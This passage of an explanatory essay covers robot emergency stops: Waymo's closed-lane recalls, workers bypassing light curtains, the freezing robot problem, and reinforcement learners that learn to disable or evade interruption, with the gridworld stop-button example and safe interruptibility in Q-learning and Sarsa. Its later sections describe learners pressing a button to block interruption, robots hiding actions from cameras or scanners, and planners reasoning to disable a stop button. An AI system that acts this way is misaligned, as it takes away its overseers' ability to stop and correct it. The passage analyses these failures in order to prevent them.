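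The problem came back that autumn. Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, reports eight incidents in closed lanes between 1 October and 6 November. Waymo released an update on 6 November to reduce the problem, but three days later, three more cars entered lanes that workers had closed with cones, according to Wilkins (2026), in *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles*. In a separate incident, a car tried to overtake police who were deliberately slowing the traffic behind them, and briefly drove onto the shoulder.

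California's Department of Motor Vehicles called Waymo's driverless freeway operations "an imminent hazard to public safety" and barred them. Waymo then stopped freeway driving nationwide, and on 19 November it filed a recall of 4,488 vehicles, apparently its whole fleet. The company reported no collisions or injuries from the closed-lane incidents. At the end of the month, it was still keeping its cars off freeways while it worked on a permanent fix.

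A second recall, filed the same day, concerned junctions where police direct traffic by hand. It followed a collision in which a car obeyed an officer's directions until something temporarily blocked its view of the officer. The reason for a stop can remain after a robot loses sight of it, as when an electrician steps behind a rack.

#### One setting cannot correct both errors

None of these reports links the closed-lane incidents to the instruction to cross dark signals more decisively, and the two involve different situations. But together they show why Waymo can't solve both problems by making its cars more cautious or less cautious in general. A car that asked for help at every unexpected cone would enter fewer closed lanes but would add to the next backlog of requests. To reduce both kinds of error, the software has to get better at telling a closed lane from an open one.

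Until it does, keeping the cars off freeways applies the stopping rule to a fleet. The company loses freeway trips, but the cars can still use other streets. Passengers may switch to human drivers, though, and Waymo told the March hearing that its cars in San Francisco have 88% fewer crashes with serious or worse injuries than human drivers do. If both are true, losing trips also reduces safety to some extent, and that effect belongs in *S*. But the 88% figure is an average over all driving, so it is weak evidence about closed freeway lanes, which the cars had entered 11 times in six weeks.

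### When caution defeats itself

A needless stop delays work. It can also create a new hazard, leave the robot with no acceptable move, or lead people to switch off the safeguard.

#### Bypassed safeguards

A needless stop delays workers immediately, but they may never see the accident that the safeguard would prevent. Suppose a light curtain stops a robot cell 20 times in an eight-hour shift and each restart takes a minute and a half. The worker loses half an hour per shift, and can get it back by taping over a sensor.

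A strict safeguard may protect people less than a tolerant one if workers sometimes disable it. Suppose the strict one detects 99% of dangerous approaches and the tolerant one 95%. If workers disable only the strict one, for more than about 4% of the time (about 19 minutes of an eight-hour shift), it detects fewer dangerous approaches overall, because 0.96 × 0.99 ≈ 0.95. The threshold is probably lower in practice, since workers are most likely to disable a safeguard when they want to reach into the cell.

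A bypass can be built openly into software as well as made secretly by a worker. For example, a program can acknowledge every stop automatically. Needless stops are also why NVIDIA lets fixed cameras switch off a forklift's onboard safety system.

#### The freezing robot

A robot in a crowd can stop because every path looks unsafe. The roboticists Peter Trautman and Andreas Krause named this the freezing robot problem in 2010. *Getting Robots Unfrozen and Unlost in Dense Pedestrian Crowds* (2018) describes one cause, an "uncertainty explosion" in which cautious predictions about nearby people together rule out every possible movement.

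A single person can leave a robot with no path that is guaranteed to be clear. Suppose someone stands in the middle of a corridor four metres wide and could walk in any direction at 1.6 metres per second. Within one second they could be up to 1.6 metres from where they started, which leaves 40 centimetres along each wall. A robot 60 centimetres wide would not fit through either gap, although the person would almost certainly let it pass.

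Better predictions of each person's movements don't fully solve the problem. If people walk towards the robot in a row, 40 centimetres apart, it will find no way through even if it knows exactly where each of them is going. It lacks a model of how they would respond to it. People make room for one another, and the 2018 paper concludes that a robot needs a model of this joint collision avoidance to move effectively in a dense crowd.

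Relying on people to cooperate can be dangerous, because someone looking at a phone may not step aside. The robot can plan as if people will make room, but keep a stopping manoeuvre ready in case they don't. This would let it move slowly through a crowd instead of having to stand still.

A robot can also try to avoid places where it might freeze. *Frozone* (Sathyamoorthy, Patel and colleagues, 2020) predicts where pedestrians will walk, marks out the area where the robot could get stuck or be in their way, and steers the robot around it. The researchers report over 80% less freezing than with earlier methods in challenging scenarios, using simulations and real indoor robots. This helps little if a crowd fills the only corridor or surrounds the robot's destination.

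#### Hazards during and after a stop

Researchers on the RECOLL demonstration project tracked a manufacturing robot and the people who shared its workspace. *Handling change during operation*, guidance by Fogliazza, Calegari and colleagues published by the University of York, reports that the most dangerous situations arose during and after the robot's emergency states. Conservative safety rules had caused these states, mostly after someone entered the shared space or interacted with the robot in a way that was not dangerous.

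Depending on the kind of stop, the operator either confirmed that the situation was under control and let the robot continue, or had to reset the whole cell and restart the work cycle. The results suggested that a full reset was more dangerous, because the robot might have stopped with a load in an area where someone could be standing. A full reset also reduced the plant's output more.

The guidance gives no counts of these situations, so we can't tell from it how much danger the needless stops added. Fogliazza and colleagues also state that the rules were so restrictive that the hazards could not hurt an operator. Their results are therefore a warning that stops can lead to dangerous situations, but they don't show that a more permissive robot would have been safer. The researchers recommend limiting access to the robot, since most of the unexpected dangerous conditions arose while it was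 working alone.

In the stopping rule, *S* is therefore rarely zero, even in a factory. If one full reset in 100,000 ends in a serious injury (an invented rate), each needless reset has an expected harm of 10 units, half the value of the lost delivery. Designers who leave out this harm will set the threshold too low.

### Learning to avoid being stopped

People choose when a robot stops, but a robot that learns by trial and error can also change how often that happens. If its training rewards only finished tasks, every stop reduces its reward, and it may learn to prevent stops as it would learn to avoid any other obstacle. It can learn this without fearing being switched off or understanding what the stops are for.

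In one of the small simulated test worlds in *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017), a learning program has to cross a square where it has a 50% chance of being interrupted, but it can first make a detour to press a button that disables the interruption. Suppose that finishing earns 100 units, being interrupted earns nothing, and the detour takes 5 units off the reward. Going straight ahead then earns 50 on average and pressing the button first earns 95, so a program that learns to maximise its reward will press the button.

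A warehouse robot might learn to approach people from outside the scanner's plane, or to hold a slipping bin where the camera can't see it. Its designers could penalize such tricks, but they would have to anticipate each one. Rewarding the robot for being stopped can also backfire. If a stop gives 60 units of reward and the rest of the task gives only 50, the robot does best by provoking a stop. Microsoft's draft code of conduct for its AI models, published in September 2026, instead sets a general priority by requiring a model to fail a task rather than work around the rules.

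#### Safe interruptibility

Laurent Orseau and Stuart Armstrong asked in 2016 how to design a learner that neither seeks nor avoids interruptions. They called this property safe interruptibility. *Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2017) restates their definition. Let *π* be the learner's own policy and *π*_INT the policy that takes over during an interruption, such as "brake and stand still". Let *I* be 1 while someone is pressing the stop button and 0 otherwise, and let *θ*ₜ be the chance at time *t* that a press takes effect. The robot then follows

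- *π*_INT with probability *I* × *θ*ₜ;
- *π* otherwise.

A learner is safely interruptible if, despite interruptions, its own learned policy converges to the policy that would be best without them. It then has no reason to prevent a stop, because it chooses its actions as if it would never be stopped.

Some common learning methods have this property and others don't. The difference lies in how they estimate the value of an action. Suppose an action brings a reward *r* and leads to a new situation *x*′, and *Q*(*x*′, *b*) is the estimated value of doing *b* there. The factor *γ* makes later rewards count for less. The method called Q-learning moves its estimate for the action towards

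*r* + *γ* max_b *Q*(*x*′, *b*)

which uses the best next action, whatever the robot really does next. The method called Sarsa moves its estimate towards

*r* + *γQ*(*x*′, *a*′)

where *a*′ is the next action that the robot really takes, including one that a stop has forced on it.

Suppose a robot enters an aisle where carrying on is worth 100 units and braking is worth nothing, and staff make it brake half the time. With no immediate reward and *γ* set to 1, Q-learning values entering the aisle at 100 and Sarsa values it at about 50. If the robot can also avoid the stop by giving up 5 units, that option is worth 95. The Q-learning robot enters the aisle and accepts the stops, whereas the Sarsa robot avoids them.

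Three conditions have to hold for the Q-learning result:

1. **The stop replaces the robot's action.** In the test world with the button, the interruption instead holds the program in place whatever it tries to do. Q-learning would treat that as a fact about the world and learn to avoid it.
2. **The robot keeps exploring.** It has to go on trying every action in every situation, or it may never find out what the best ones are worth.
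3. **Stops do not always take effect during learning.** The chance *θ*ₜ has to stay below 1 so that interruptions can't cut the robot off from part of its task for good. It rises towards 1 over time, so that the robot eventually obeys almost every press.

#### Limits of the result

The third condition is a serious problem for a real machine. If *θ*ₜ is 0.99, the robot ignores one press in 100, which is not allowed for an emergency stop. Engineers can train the robot in simulation, where an ignored press hurts nobody, or keep a hardware stop that always works and accept that the robot may learn some tasks less well.

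The guarantee also covers only the robot's long-run behavior and doesn't limit what it does before then. The standard proof that Q-learning finds the best policy assumes a table with a separate entry for every combination of situation and action. A robot that learns from camera images uses a neural network instead, so the proof doesn't apply. *AI Safety Gridworlds* adds that policy-gradient methods, another large family of learning methods, are not safely interruptible by default, though a simple modification can sometimes make them so.

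The result covers only what a machine learns from being interrupted, and a machine could come to resist a stop in other ways. A planner that has a description of the stop button and the single goal of finishing its task can infer that disabling the button would help, even if it has never been stopped. This is another reason to keep the circuit that cuts the motor power out of the controller's reach.

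The 2017 paper on decentralised learning discusses a further difficulty that arises when several robots learn together. If staff often stop one robot, the robot behind it is repeatedly delayed. To the second robot, those stops are part of its environment, like the interruption in the test world, so it can learn to avoid them even if it is indifferent to being stopped itself.

Indifference also has a drawback, because a robot that learns as if stops never happened can't learn from them that it was driving too close to people. It also won't learn to take a slightly longer route around a busy aisle, which the warehouse's operators would want. The Sarsa robot would learn to take the detour, but it would learn to disable the button in the same way if that lost less reward. To teach the robot caution without teaching it to avoid being stopped, designers can penalize the danger itself, for example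 every second the robot spends too close to a person, whether or not anyone stops it.
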